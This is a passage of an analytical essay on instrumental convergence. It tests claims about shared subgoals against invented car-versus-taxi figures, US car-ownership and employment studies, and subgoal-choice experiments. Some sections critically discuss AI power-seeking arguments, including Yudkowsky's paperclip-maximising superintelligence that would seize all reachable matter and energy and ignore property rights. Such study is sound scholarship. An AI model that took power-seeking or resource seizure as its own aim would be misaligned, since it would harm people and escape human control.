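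### Common subtasks

If the overlap depends on the world, it may arise because real problems contain many of the same smaller problems. The pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022), who posts on the forum LessWrong, argues this in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, and thinks these common subtasks explain both why agents share subgoals and why general intelligence is possible.

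The argument begins with the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which every problem-solving method does equally well when averaged over all possible tasks. Even correct arithmetic does no better than incorrect arithmetic on this average, because for every possible test that rewards correct sums there is another that penalises them. Correct arithmetic is useful to us because we face the first kind of test far more often. If real tasks had nothing in common, tailcalled argues, each would need its own method and nobody could be generally intelligent.

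According to tailcalled, the features that make an AI system useful also give it convergent subgoals. A program that can classify only one image is almost worthless, while one that can classify images in general is valuable. Similarly, an AI that can earn money is useful to its owner because money helps with many other things. tailcalled concludes that "we want power-seeking and instrumental convergence" and that the unsolved problem is how to direct them.

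Logan Zoellner objected in the comments that the root of intelligence is simplicity, not shared subtasks. He imagined looking for one algorithm that, on a Turing machine (an idealised computer), does well at two tasks with no common subgoals, such as factoring large integers and winning at Go. He thought instrumental convergence was irrelevant here because there are no real-world resources to acquire. But he argued that an algorithm that assumes simpler explanations are more likely would still do better than one that doesn't.

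tailcalled replied that different games of Go have plenty in common. They start from the same empty board, and the same patterns of stones recur. Go and factoring have much less in common, which is why people use basically different algorithms for them. Both do benefit from computing power, however, and people use computers for both.

The reply seems right about actual computers, where processors and electricity are limited and a player might want more of them. But it doesn't show that the two tasks would share a subgoal on Zoellner's idealised machine, where there is no extra hardware to get. His example is another version of the button room. Removing the shared resource also removes most of the convergence, as tailcalled's account should predict.

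Zoellner may still be right that a preference for simplicity matters more to intelligence. That would weaken tailcalled's theory of intelligence, but not necessarily the explanation of shared subgoals. The tasks people face could have common parts whether or not those parts explain how intelligence works.

### Shortcuts that don't depend on the goal

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tries to explain the overlap by looking at how planners think. He observes that people don't plan a trip to the grocery store by comparing every possible trip. They start with whatever constrains them most. A busy person first finds a free hour and then picks whichever store is closest to where she will be. She can think about the route and the space in the boot later.

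Wentworth calls this relaxing the problem. You ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem and use the answer to guide your search for a full plan. In a maze, for example, you can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which directions to try first. The landmark researchers did something similar when they pretended that actions never make anything false.

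The resulting rules of thumb depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Finding a free hour first helps a busy person plan a workout, a holiday or a trip to the cinema, but someone with nothing but free time gains little from it. Straight-line distance helps with planning most road trips but is useless for moderating an online debate. Wentworth explains this by saying that planners in the same environment keep running into the same few stable constraints, such as physical laws, human laws and limits on how much a person can carry.

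This helps explain why a planner would notice shared subgoals and reuse what it has learned about them. Someone who has worked out how to get across town doesn't have to start again for each new errand. But it would be circular to use this to explain why shared subgoals exist in the first place, because Wentworth cites instrumental convergence as the reason the same few constraints so often matter most.

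A critic doubted that training would produce such general shortcuts in an AI system with only one goal. It might instead produce more efficient shortcuts that work only for that goal. Wentworth answered that even a single goal creates many smaller ones. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can look for routes to Sacramento or San Francisco on the way, and a method that solves all of these is useful. The critic accepted that a system could work like this but still expected real ones to rely more on what they had learned for their particular tasks.

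An agent with only one aim may still have a variety of subproblems, so it can benefit from general methods as a person with many aims does. But it won't necessarily want a car, because a car might not help with any of those subproblems.

### Planning better

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar come closest to defending the structure claim. They argue that all the familiar convergent subgoals are ways of bringing about more or better planners with the agent's current goal. An agent that can't reach its goal with an obvious action can pass the problem on to its future self, and should try to leave that future self in a better position. Staying alive preserves a planner with that goal, and learning gives the planner a more accurate picture of the world.

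One of their examples is glancing up from your phone as you walk through a building. You see where the door is, so you can better decide when to reach for the handle.

A car is a less clear example of something that improves planning, because it doesn't improve the woman's predictions or help her reason more clearly. It does give her more actions to choose from, and Kokotajlo and Kumar count a limited choice of actions as one reason planning can be ineffective. By that standard, buying a car makes her a better planner, but so does almost anything else that helps her reach her goal.

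They anticipated the complaint that their claim is trivial because they defined "planner" and "better" so broadly that every useful step may improve planning by definition. They answered "fair enough" and said they were offering a helpful way to think about agency, not a discovery that mattered by itself. They also agreed that more detailed lists of convergent subgoals are useful.

That is a reasonable defence of a way of looking at things, but it limits what the claim can predict. One reader pointed out that you could just as easily reverse the claim and say that better planning serves the pursuit of resources, because it lets you use resources you couldn't use before. To predict whether the woman will buy a car, take the bus or study a map, you would still need to know which would bring her closest to her goal.

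Kokotajlo and Kumar think a planner should take an obvious action that leads directly to its goal rather than go on preparing forever. In the plain button room, it would press the button. Another version has ten locked doors and a separate set of keys for each goal. No key is useful for more than one goal, but an agent that doesn't know where its keys are could benefit from a better memory or a faster way of searching, whichever button it wants to reach.

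When plans are hard to find, getting better at finding them helps with almost any goal. This is probably the best case for saying that planning produces shared subgoals even when the goals have no physical means in common. But the agent must have some way to improve, such as a faster computer within reach, and the improvement must carry over from one search to another. That requires the problems to have something in common that the agent can learn. If someone hid several keys, each according to a different rule, skill at finding one might not help with the next.

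## Which subgoal is shared: a car, transport or resources in general?

Whether two plans share a subgoal depends partly on how the subgoal is described, so a claim about how widely agents share a subgoal has to specify which one it means. If one woman goes to hospital by taxi and another drives there in her own car, both have found transport, but only the second has acquired a car. An observer would have been right to predict that both would want transport, but wrong about the first woman if he had predicted that both would want a car.

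### Taxis or a car

Suppose, using new invented figures, that a car costs 4,000 a year plus 2 per trip, and a taxi costs 20 per trip. For *n* trips a year, owning a car costs 4,000 + 2*n* and taking taxis costs 20*n*. Owning is cheaper when 18*n* exceeds 4,000, which means 223 or more trips a year.

| Trips a year | Cost by taxi | Cost with own car | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 4,100 | Taxi |
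| 222 | 4,440 | 4,444 | Taxi |
| 223 | 4,460 | 4,446 | Car |
| 250 | 5,000 | 4,500 | Car |

Someone with one aim that takes 50 trips a year, such as visiting a parent most weekends, should take taxis, because a car would cost her 3,100 more. With five such aims, she would make 250 trips a year and save 500 by buying a car. But if five people have one of those aims each, each should take taxis, just as none of the townspeople bought a car when each had only one aim.

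The five could also share a car. It would cost them 4,500 for 250 trips, or 900 each, compared with 1,000 each for taxis, though saving 100 each may not be worth the arguments over who uses it when. A taxi firm does much the same thing on a larger scale. It owns cars because it serves many people's aims, just as the woman owns one because she has many aims of her own.

The result depends on the fare. If a taxi cost more than 82 per trip, even someone with a single 50-trip aim would save money by buying a car, so all five people would buy one. If it cost 6, the break-even point would rise to 1,000 trips and the woman with five aims would take taxis too. At all of these fares everyone has access to transport, provided that each trip is worth what it costs. The example therefore supports convergence on access more firmly than convergence on ownership. Some people would stay at home if taxis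 and cars were both expensive enough, but convergence on access holds over a much wider range of prices.

### Not knowing which trips you will want

So far everyone has known how many trips they will make. Suppose instead that a woman has applied for a job that involves a lot of travel. There is an 80 per cent chance that she will make 100 trips next year and a 20 per cent chance that she will make 1,000. Her expected number of trips is 280, which gives an expected cost of 5,600 with taxis or 4,560 with a car. If she has to choose now, she should buy the car, even though she will most likely make only 100 trips, in which case taxis would have been cheaper.

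But if she hears about the job before the year starts, she can wait and buy a car only if she gets it. Her expected cost is then 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 6,000 = 2,800, far less than the cost of buying straight away. Uncertainty about future aims favours owning only when the expected use is high enough and waiting is difficult or expensive, as it might be if there were a long waiting list for cars. She would also have little reason to wait if she could resell a car at once for what she paid.

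Keeping options open can also favour owning a car, because taxis may not be available when someone needs them. Economists use the term option value for what someone would pay to keep a means available even though she may never use it. Take a woman who makes 100 trips a year, so a car costs her 2,200 a year more than taxis. Suppose she has a one in ten chance each year of urgently needing to travel at night and finding no taxi. The car is worth the extra money if that journey is worth more than 22,000 to her. Getting medical treatment in time may well be worth that much, though a concert almost certainly isn't.

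The wish to keep options open can be a reason to own a car or a reason not to. Taking taxis leaves her money free for other things and lets her decide later, while owning a car protects her against a shortage of taxis, a steep rise in fares or a driver who refuses to take her. An agent that expects others to refuse it service therefore has a reason to own transport, whatever it plans to use the transport for.

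Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between sets of options from which a person will later pick one. He assumed that a set is always at least as good as any smaller set inside it, and allowed two sets together to be strictly better than either alone. Suppose a woman will want to visit either a farm or the city next week, with equal probability. The car is worth 10 to her for the farm and 4 for the city, and the train is worth 4 for the farm and 10 for the city. Having only the car is worth 7 on average, and so is having only the train. Having both is worth 10, because she can pick the better one when the time comes. In general, a set of options *A* is worth

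*V*(*A*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) · max *u*(*a*, *s*),

where *s* is what she might turn out to want, *p*(*s*) is its probability, and the maximum is over the options *a* in *A*. If she already knew that she was going to the farm, the train would add nothing.

Kreps's theorem instead starts from a person's choices and shows that someone who chooses in this way acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. If a woman pays to keep both a car and a rail pass, an observer can't tell whether she has many aims now or will have only one, which she can't yet predict. An agent with a single aim may therefore collect general means much as the woman with five aims does, as long as it doesn't know what that aim will require.

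This still doesn't settle whether she will buy a car. Kreps's assumption ranks a set of options only against the smaller sets inside it. If she spends 4,000 on a car, she can make trips she couldn't otherwise make, but she can no longer spend that money on something else, such as a new roof, so neither set of options contains the other. Tarsney makes the same point about power in general, observing that most if not all real choices close off some possibilities that the alternatives would have left open.

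### From one car to resources in general

The observer in the first paragraph could have described the shared step more or less broadly, from getting a particular car to getting resources of any kind. In an imaginary town of 100 people with one aim each, we can count how many of their best plans fit each description. The numbers are again invented.

| What the plan includes | People whose best plan includes it | What an observer can predict about such a person |
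|---|---|---|
| Buying the blue hatchback at the dealer's | 1 | Which car she will buy, and where |
| Owning a car | 12 | She will deal with someone who sells cars |
| Access to transport | 70 | She will arrange some way of getting around |
| Money | 90 | She will earn, save or borrow |
| Resources of some kind | 98 | Almost nothing |

A broader description of a subgoal fits more people but predicts less about each of them. "She will want money" is true of nearly everyone in town, but you can't use it to predict whether she will be at work or at the bank. It also covers ways of getting money that most people would never consider. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it.

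A broad description isn't much use to the agent either. As tailcalled points out, "acquire resources" isn't a basic action an agent can carry out, and turning it into one takes a lot more thought. The baker looks for an affordable van with room for her trays, not for resources or even transport in general. It may take an observer to notice that she and the concert-goer want the same kind of thing.

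An argument by Yudkowsky on Arbital supports this reading. People on an aeroplane bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere, he writes, and it would be a mistake to conclude that they must all have a drive to buy plane tickets. Similarly, an agent's plan can include transport without the agent wanting transport in general, so the subgoal that two agents share may exist only in the observer's description.

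The shared subgoal can be defined even more broadly. In the comments on tailcalled's post, jacob_cannell suggested replacing the term "power-seeking" with "optionality-seeking". He argued that friendships give people more options later, such as invitations, support and business opportunities, so it can make sense to give up some wealth to strengthen them. That seems true, but it means that earning money and giving it away can both count as seeking options. We couldn't predict which of the two a person would do if we knew only that she would seek options.

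The rows of the table differ in kind as well as breadth. The blue hatchback is a car, and owning a car is a way of having access to transport, but money isn't a kind of transport. Someone who borrows a neighbour's car has transport without spending money, and someone on an empty road at midnight may have a full wallet but no transport. Money comes lower in the table because it serves more aims than a car does, since people can exchange it more easily for transport and many other things.

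### Fungibility

A thing is fungible if another instance of it serves just as well, or if its owner can easily exchange it for something else. Money is fungible in both senses. Any ten-pound note is as good as any other, and a person can use it to buy bread or a bus ticket, or to pay part of a hospital bill. New cars of the same model are nearly fungible in the first sense, but an owner who wants to exchange her car for something else has to find a buyer and will probably lose money on the sale.

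Suppose a woman will soon need either a car or an operation, with equal probability, and each costs 10,000. If she has 10,000 in cash, she can pay for whichever she needs. If she has already bought the car and can resell it for only 8,000, she has a 50 per cent chance of being 2,000 short for the operation. If a dealer would buy the car back for 9,990, it would hardly matter whether she held the car or the cash. How fungible a car is depends on how many people want to buy one and how easily they can judge its condition, not on what its owner wants.

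Money depends even more on other people, because it is useful only where they accept it. On an island where nobody traded, a stranded traveller could use a car to get across, at least until the fuel ran out, but her cash would be worthless. Even where people do trade, money does little for a woman whose only aim is for her brother to forgive her. Tarsney treats money, energy and computing power as resources that could make an agent better at pursuing whatever goals it sets itself, but he acknowledges that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that they help with every end.

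The more uses a resource has, the less it reveals about its owner's aims. If you see a woman book a taxi to the hospital, you have a fair idea of what she wants, but if you see her earning money, you have almost none. Because money has so many uses, you can also reasonably guess that a person wants it when you don't know their aims.

### Arbital's definition

Yudkowsky, who wrote Arbital's entry on instrumental convergence, builds the choice of description into his definition. He starts with policies, which are rules for what to do in whatever situation arises. Let Π be the set of all policies open to an agent, and let *X* be the policies that fit some simple description, such as "acquires a car". Each goal has a best policy, the one with the highest expected utility for that goal. *X* is a convergent strategy if, for most goals that can be stated briefly, the best policy is in *X*. If *U*ₖ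 is the utility function for goal *k*, this means that for most *k*

argmax E[*U*ₖ | π] ∈ *X*,

where the maximum is over all policies π in Π.

To make "most goals" more precise, Yudkowsky suggests taking every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language and keeping those that work as utility functions, meaning that a computer can evaluate them in a reasonable time and realistically search for policies that score well on them. *X* passes his test if at least 90 per cent of these goals seem to have their best findable policy in *X*.

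He asks only for an intuitive judgement about whether a strategy passes. The choice of programs matters too. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so about half the strings in his range are exactly 1,000 bits long. Unless the filter changes this a great deal, counting each program once gives most of the weight to fairly elaborate goals. These goals would also be a very different sample from the townspeople's aims. Anyone trying to prove convergence has to work out how to choose a fair sample of goals.

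Yudkowsky's main example is about transporting materials and energy. In it, you land on a distant planet and find giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. You would guess that intelligent aliens had built this, even if you had no idea whether they were making cars or computers. Pipes would be useful because many goals involve mining materials in one place and using them in another. Many goals also need energy, which superconducting cables carry efficiently. Diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common as products, but the best ways to deliver energy to their factories are probably very similar.

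Yudkowsky says that nobody knows yet whether superconductors are the best possible way to move energy, but that the best way, whatever it is, probably wouldn't depend much on the product. He thus broadens the description from superconducting cables to efficient transport of energy. This makes the claim more plausible for the same reason that broadening "cars" to "transport" does.

The guess about aliens also needs much less than 90 per cent convergence. Suppose you initially think a strange structure is 1,000 times more likely to be natural than artificial. Suppose one alien structure in ten contains superconducting cables, but only one natural formation in ten million does. Finding the cables multiplies the odds of an alien builder by a million, so they are now 1,000 to 1 in favour of aliens. But if you knew only that aliens had built something on the next planet, you would be wrong to expect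 cables there, because nine out of ten alien structures don't have them.

We can infer a builder from a cable as long as cables are very rare in nature, but we can predict that a builder will use cables only if most builders do. AI alignment theorists want to make the second kind of inference, from a system's goal to what it will do, and the alien structure supports that less than its vividness suggests.

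### When there is a better alternative

Yudkowsky's definition requires the best policy, so a means that merely helps doesn't qualify. A $20,000 ticket to San Francisco doesn't qualify when another seller charges $400. Similarly, a car doesn't qualify for someone whose only aim requires 50 trips to her parent's house, because taxis would get her there for about a quarter of the cost.

A broader description avoids this problem by including the rival option. "Buys a ticket" covers both sellers, and "gets access to transport" covers both cars and taxis. Refuting the broader claim would require a better plan that uses no transport at all, such as a video call to the parent. Arbital's general rule is that if somebody finds a specific strategy outside *X* that beats every obvious strategy inside it, we should assign a very low probability to *X* being convergent until somebody finds a better strategy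 inside it.

Yudkowsky applies the rule to a superintelligent AI that wants only paperclips. He thinks it could get about 10⁵⁵ of them by expanding as fast as possible and using all the matter it could reach. Trading with humans and respecting their property might get it more paperclips than doing nothing, but he sees no way to get that many through trade. He therefore rejects "obey property rights" as a convergent strategy. On the same assumptions, the best plan would not include acquiring money either, because money is useful only to an agent that trades. It would still include acquiring matter and energy, which the AI could convert into what it needed without anyone's agreement.

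A narrow strategy can help you predict how well an agent will do, even if it isn't the best strategy. Yudkowsky argues that if expanding as fast as possible would yield 10⁵⁵ paperclips, you should expect the AI to get at least that many, whatever it actually does. Likewise, suppose a patient cares only about reaching every appointment, and buying a car would give her a 95 per cent chance of doing so. If she plans competently, you can expect her to arrange at least that chance, but you still don't know whether she will buy a car.

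### Descriptions that are too broad

Yudkowsky also explains why he prefers broad descriptions for very capable agents. To know exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to be as good at chess as it is, but you could still be confident that it would win. Similarly, he says, we can't foresee exactly how a superintelligence will get matter and energy, but we could be fairly sure that it would choose "Gather more resources later" over "Never gather any more resources later".

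That is probably right, but "never" makes it an easy prediction, because even buying a sandwich tomorrow counts as gathering more resources. Predicting that Deep Blue will win is much more informative, because its opponent is trying to prevent that and most ways of moving the pieces would lose.

A description can be so broad that the claim becomes empty. Every best policy falls within "does something" or "takes whatever steps serve its goal best", so both descriptions pass the 90 per cent test, but neither helps predict what an agent will do. They also meet Yudkowsky's requirement that the description be simple. "Goal seeking" has the same problem. Another commenter on tailcalled's post, leogao, suggested it because he thought "optionality" wasn't quite the right word. Any agent with a goal is goal-seeking, so saying that such agents converge on goal seeking only repeats that they have goals.

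Tarsney quotes a similar complaint from Gallow, that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without sacrifice, then it is trivially true that power is worth having. Tarsney instead defines power by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, rather than by the agent's particular ends. He accepts that his basic results are mathematically elementary, but replies that they also imply that an agent may accept a sacrifice or a risk to gain power. He adds that more specific subgoals, such as survival and information, plausibly count as forms of power in his sense, so the general result lends them some support.

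The second reply is stronger when someone has shown independently that a specific thing widens an agent's options. An agent that survives can usually bring about whatever its destruction would have, simply by doing nothing, and it can also do much more. This is a substantive claim that could be false in an unusual enough case, whereas the corresponding claim about the car is false in an ordinary case because the car costs 4,000 a year. Facts like these make up most of the content of the convergence claim, but they can be easy to overlook when power is defined broadly enough.

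A broad description of a subgoal is informative only if you can tell whether a plan fits it without knowing the agent's goal. You can do this if "resources" means money, fuel or electricity, since you can check the agent's bank account or read its meter, but not if it means whatever helps the agent reach its goal.

It also helps to ask how many plans would fit the description by chance. Suppose each person in the imaginary town could follow any of 1,000 plans, of which 950 include acquiring some resource and 20 include buying a car. If people chose plans at random, about 95 in 100 would acquire resources and 2 would buy cars. According to the table, 98 of the best plans include resources and 12 include a car. Resources pass the 90 per cent test and cars fail it badly, but choosing the best plan makes a person six times as likely to buy a car and hardly any more likely to acquire a resource.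 The exact ratio depends on how you count plans, since driving to the same place by two routes could be one plan or two, but we learn little from finding that the best plans fit a description that almost every plan fits.

Stating an amount is another way to make the claim more specific. Yudkowsky says that an agent would have reason to use every joule it could get if, for every plan, there were a better plan that used one more joule. In his example, an agent that wants a button to stay pressed might use the energy of another star to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. "Acquires as much energy as it can" is a bold prediction because it rules out almost everything that people do, but it needs much stronger assumptions than "acquires some energy". Yudkowsky makes an exception for agents whose goals take limited effort in a limited region and who also want to avoid a large impact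 on the world.

"Gets access to transport" does fairly well by these standards. You can check whether someone is able to get across town without knowing her reasons for going, and there are real alternatives, such as having things delivered, calling instead of visiting, or staying at home to write a novel. In the imaginary town, 30 people out of 100 do best with one of these alternatives. If deliveries and video calls became good enough, the same might be true of most of the others, and access to transport would then no longer be a convergent subgoal there.

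## Do people with different aims in fact acquire transport?

In the imaginary town, owning a car was the best plan for 12 people in 100. *Car Ownership Statistics*, an insurance website's digest of Census data, reports that 92 per cent of American households have at least one car, even though those households presumably want very different things.

In New York City, 56.7 per cent of households had no vehicle in 2024, roughly seven times the national share, according to Census Bureau data cited by Fox in *New York Isn't the Only Place You Don't Need a Car*. New Yorkers commute, visit their parents and go to concerts as people elsewhere do, so a difference in aims probably doesn't explain much of this gap.

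The national figure is also weaker evidence for convergence than it looks, because it counts households. A household often contains several people with dozens of aims between them, so it is more like the woman with five aims than any one of the five townspeople. Some members may never use the car. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 10 Americans rarely or never drive a car* (2024), 10 per cent of adults said they seldom or never drive.

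### Why New York is different

Carless households cluster in a few places. Streetsblog LA's *U.S. Cities Have More Car-Free Households Than You Think* (2021) reports that more than 75 per cent of households live without a car in only 350 of the country's census tracts, 312 of them in New York City. Fox adds that the cities ranked second and third for carless households are just across the Hudson River. We would expect this if dense streets and frequent trains make a car less useful.

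Income also affects who has a vehicle, but it can't be the whole explanation. Blumenberg, Pierce and Smart (2015), in *Transportation Access, Residential Location, and Economic Opportunity*, report that nearly 80 per cent of American adults below the poverty line lived in a household with a vehicle in 2010. In the ten metropolitan areas they studied, which include New York, 65 per cent did. Both figures are for people below the poverty line, so something other than income probably explains most of the difference.

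Blumenberg and colleagues also report car ownership among poor families in two experiments with housing vouchers, which help tenants pay their rent. The table shows it alongside the share of all commuters in each area who used public transport in 2000.

| Metropolitan area | Commuters using public transport (%) | Families with a car when they joined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| New York | 45 | 6 |
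| Boston | 14 | 23 |
| Chicago | 12 | 13 |
| Los Angeles | 7 | 42 |
| Baltimore | 6 | 4 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Atlanta | 4 | 33 |
| Houston | 4 | 24 |
| Spokane | 3 | 60 |
| Augusta | 1 | 48 |
| Fresno | 1 | 45 |

New York and Los Angeles fit the idea that people buy cars where public transport is poor. Baltimore doesn't, since few commuters there used public transport and hardly any of the families had a car. They may well have needed one but been unable to afford it. Families in the second experiment had higher incomes and joined later, after the federal government had abolished a rule that limited the value of cars owned by families on welfare to $1,500. A car can be very useful to people who can't afford one or who would lose their benefits if they bought one.

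I would not try to divide the gap exactly between density, public transport and income, because people also choose where to live. Someone who dislikes driving has a reason to move to New York, so the city's figure may partly reflect who chooses to live there. Even in New York, the number of cars residents owned rose by 12.1 per cent between 2012 and 2021, to about 2,077,000, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Komanoff Dissects New York City's Car Baby Boom* (2023).

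People who don't own a car often still travel in one. Blumenberg and Pierce (2016), in *A Driving Factor in Moving to Opportunity*, note that over six million poor American adults live in households without a car, and that 30 per cent of them commute by car, either sharing lifts or borrowing one. A slightly higher percentage use public transport. Ownership figures therefore understate how many people have arranged some way of getting around.

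### Cars and jobs

The usefulness claim is that cars help people, and ownership figures show only that people get them. Researchers have tested the claim mostly by looking at employment, a convenient choice because wages serve so many other aims. But employed people can more easily afford cars, so they would own more of them than the unemployed even if a car had never helped anyone find a job.

*Driving to Opportunity* (Pendall, Hayes and colleagues, 2014) used data from two housing voucher experiments. The first, Moving to Opportunity, began in 1994 and randomly assigned families to receive a voucher usable only in low-poverty neighbourhoods, a voucher without that restriction, or no voucher. Researchers surveyed the families when they joined and again in 2000 or 2001. The study compared changes in car ownership with changes in employment for 3,199 participants, adjusting for age, education,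 neighbourhood and other factors.

Participants who gained or kept a car did better than those who never had one. The study reports that a car doubled the probability of finding a job and quadrupled the probability of being employed at both surveys. Strictly, these factors apply to the ratio of each probability to the probability of being out of work at both surveys. As an invented example, suppose 30 out of 100 jobless people without cars find work and 70 don't. Doubling the ratio of 30 to 70 gives 60 to 70, so about 46 out of 100 similar people with cars would find work, not 60.

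This is still a large difference, but the experiment assigned vouchers at random, not cars, and the vouchers had no detectable effect on employment. The finding about cars is a correlation, and it may not simply be an effect of driving to work. Participants who had lost a car between the surveys were also more likely to be employed at the time of both surveys than participants who never had one. The car may have helped them before they lost it, but perhaps people who manage to get a car are also more likely to manage to hold a job.

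Blumenberg and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, accept that they can't rule this out. Some participants may have found the job first and then bought the car, and skill or motivation may explain both. In the researchers' model of earnings, unmeasured factors associated with higher pay were also associated with owning a car.

The results for public transport have a similar problem. Living within a 15-minute walk of a bus stop was associated with a fourteenfold increase in the same kind of ratio for being employed at both surveys, but it didn't predict finding a job. Blumenberg and Pierce suggest that people who already have jobs may move to places where they can commute by bus.

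The second experiment, Welfare to Work, gives slightly better evidence about which came first. Pendall and colleagues found that people who had a car at the start were more likely to find work later and to keep it. A job that someone finds next year can't have paid for the car she has now, though her motivation could still explain both. The pattern varied by place, and in Houston having a car predicted keeping a job but not finding one.

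Ong (2002), in *Car ownership and welfare-to-work*, tried to separate the effect of owning a car from the effect of having a job. He used insurance premiums and population density to predict who would own a car, since getting a job doesn't directly change either. Among welfare recipients in Los Angeles, predicted car ownership was associated with a 9-percentage-point rise in employment, or 12 points in another version of the paper. The method works only if premiums and density affect employment solely through car ownership. That seems doubtful for density, which also affects how many jobs are within walking distance.

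*Car ownership, employment, and earnings* (Raphael and Rice, 2002) also links owning a car to higher employment, longer hours and better hourly pay, according to Pendall and colleagues. Blumenberg and colleagues list it among the studies that allow for employment affecting car ownership as well as the reverse. *Disentangling the role of cars and transit in employment and labor earnings* (2020), which used a national panel survey from 1999 to 2015, found that access to a car strongly predicted later economic benefit. A car probably helps poor Americans find and keep work, but I wouldn't rely heavily on any particular estimate of how much.

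Pendall and colleagues found that having a job at the start of the study strongly predicted owning a car several years later. If people buy cars once they have wages, they are pursuing transport, whether or not the car helped them get the job.

### What people bought with extra cash

A cleaner way to find out what people pursue is to give some of them money at random and see what they buy. The research organisation OpenResearch did this by giving 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*). The participants were between 21 and 40, lived in Illinois or Texas, and had average household incomes of about $30,000 a year, according to Ms. Magazine's *The Results of the Biggest Study on Guaranteed Income Programs*.

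The larger payments raised total measured spending by about $310 a month. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* lists increases of $67 for food, $52 for rent and $50 for transport. Axios' *How extra cash changes lives* (2024) reports that recipients were also more likely to take out a car loan or a mortgage. So people who could spend the money on anything spent a noticeable part of it on transport.

Recipients didn't especially favour transport, though. According to J-PAL's summary, which has the same title as the paper, they spent 8.2 per cent more than the comparison group on car payments and insurance, 6.9 per cent more on food, 8.6 per cent more on rent and 7.8 per cent more overall. It looks as if they mostly bought somewhat more of what people like them were already buying.

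The estimated effect also varied with people's initial income. Transport spending rose by $57 a month for the lowest income group and $65 for the middle one, but fell by $4 for the highest. Only the $65 increase was statistically significant. Perhaps the better-off recipients already had the transport they needed.

An average increase of $50 could mean that everyone spent $50 more or that one person in ten spent $500 more. Elizabeth Rhodes, who worked on the study, was struck by how varied the spending was. In Ms. Magazine's *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*, she says that one participant needed to pay for a funeral and another had finished cosmetology school but couldn't afford the licence. She contrasts the cash, which people spent on many different things, with housing vouchers, which everyone spends on housing.

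### Choosing waypoints

None of these studies recorded what each person ultimately wanted. In a laboratory, researchers can set both the goals and the layout of the world. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, did this with a small imaginary town.

Forty people learned which of a town's ten locations were next to each other, without seeing a map. Each location had three neighbours. The participants then heard that they would make deliveries between random locations and could first choose a site for a bus stop that they could jump to from anywhere. A single link joined the town's two halves, which had five locations each. From any location, five of the other nine were in the opposite half, so five in nine random deliveries had to cross that link. The locations at its two ends were landmarks for all of those deliveries.

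After adjustment for chance, participants made one of these two locations their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. They had worked out which places would serve the most errands from purely local information, before they knew what the errands were.

Three smaller experiments tested whether people think this way without a bus stop to prompt them. Ten people learned a town of 19 locations, and when Solway and colleagues asked them to name places along a route, they tended to name the bottleneck first. Another 21 people answered more quickly when asked whether a route passed through the bottleneck than when asked about other places. The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move pieces between posts. The puzzle's possible positions form three groups with narrow connections between them. When a problem had two equally short solutions, 17 of the 35 participants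 usually chose the one that crossed fewer of these connections, and seven usually chose the other.

Solway and colleagues had predicted these choices with a model that divides a task in the way that makes the solutions to a whole set of problems easiest to discover. But many theories predict that people will notice an obvious bottleneck, so people's choices in these towns couldn't show which theory was right.

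*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) therefore used 30 networks of eight places, sampled at random from a much larger set. Many had no obvious bottleneck. The analysis covered 806 people recruited online, who each practised on one network. For each of ten pairs of places, participants then chose a place they would visit on the way from one to the other and, separately, a place they would set as a subgoal. Finally, they chose one place they would like to be able to teleport to.

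Correa and colleagues proposed that people choose subgoals that save them planning as well as steps. For a set of subgoals *Z*, their model calculates

*V*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*s*, *g*) · (steps + planning time),

where *p*(*s*, *g*) is the probability of having to get from *s* to *g*, and the planner uses the best sequence of subgoals from *Z* for each trip. The best set has the highest *V*. They compared this with earlier models and with simple rules of thumb. One of these was betweenness centrality, which measures how often a place lies on the shortest route between two others, averaged over all possible trips.

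The table shows how much better each model predicted the choices than random guessing did. Higher numbers are better, but only numbers in the same column can be compared.

| Model | Place to visit on the way | Subgoal | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Planning cost | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Solway and colleagues' model | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| How often the participant had visited the place | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
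| Number of neighbours | 1,923 | 2,534 | 116 |

Betweenness predicted the answers to all three questions best. The planning-cost model came second, and Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like betweenness as a substitute that takes less computation. How they do so is unclear, because calculating betweenness exactly means finding the best routes between every pair of places, which the participants are unlikely to have done.

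People's stated subgoals were only loosely related to the routes they took. When several routes were equally short, participants had taken one that passed through their stated subgoal 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 70.5 per cent expected if they had chosen among those routes at random.

Both experiments support the idea that people look for means that serve many possible goals. They are weaker evidence about agents with one goal each, because every participant expected many different trips. Correa and colleagues' model assumes that a person uses the same subgoals for all the trips she might make, so its success can't show that separate agents with separate goals would choose the same ones. Choosing a waypoint or a bus stop was also free, unlike buying a car.

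### Agents that plan differently

In the planning-cost model, the best subgoals depend on how the planner searches, which is a specific reason for caution about agents unlike people. In one simulation, Correa and colleagues gave several search methods a subgoal halfway along a route. The subgoal sped up two methods that search systematically but slowed one that wandered at random, because that method could often have stumbled on the goal without passing through the halfway point.

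Every delivery across Solway's town has to cross the link, but a planner that could consider every route at once would not need to think of the link first or treat it as a subgoal. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks that learn to navigate graphs also develop human-like preferences for subgoals. This suggests that the preferences aren't peculiar to human brains, though the evidence covers only one kind of task.

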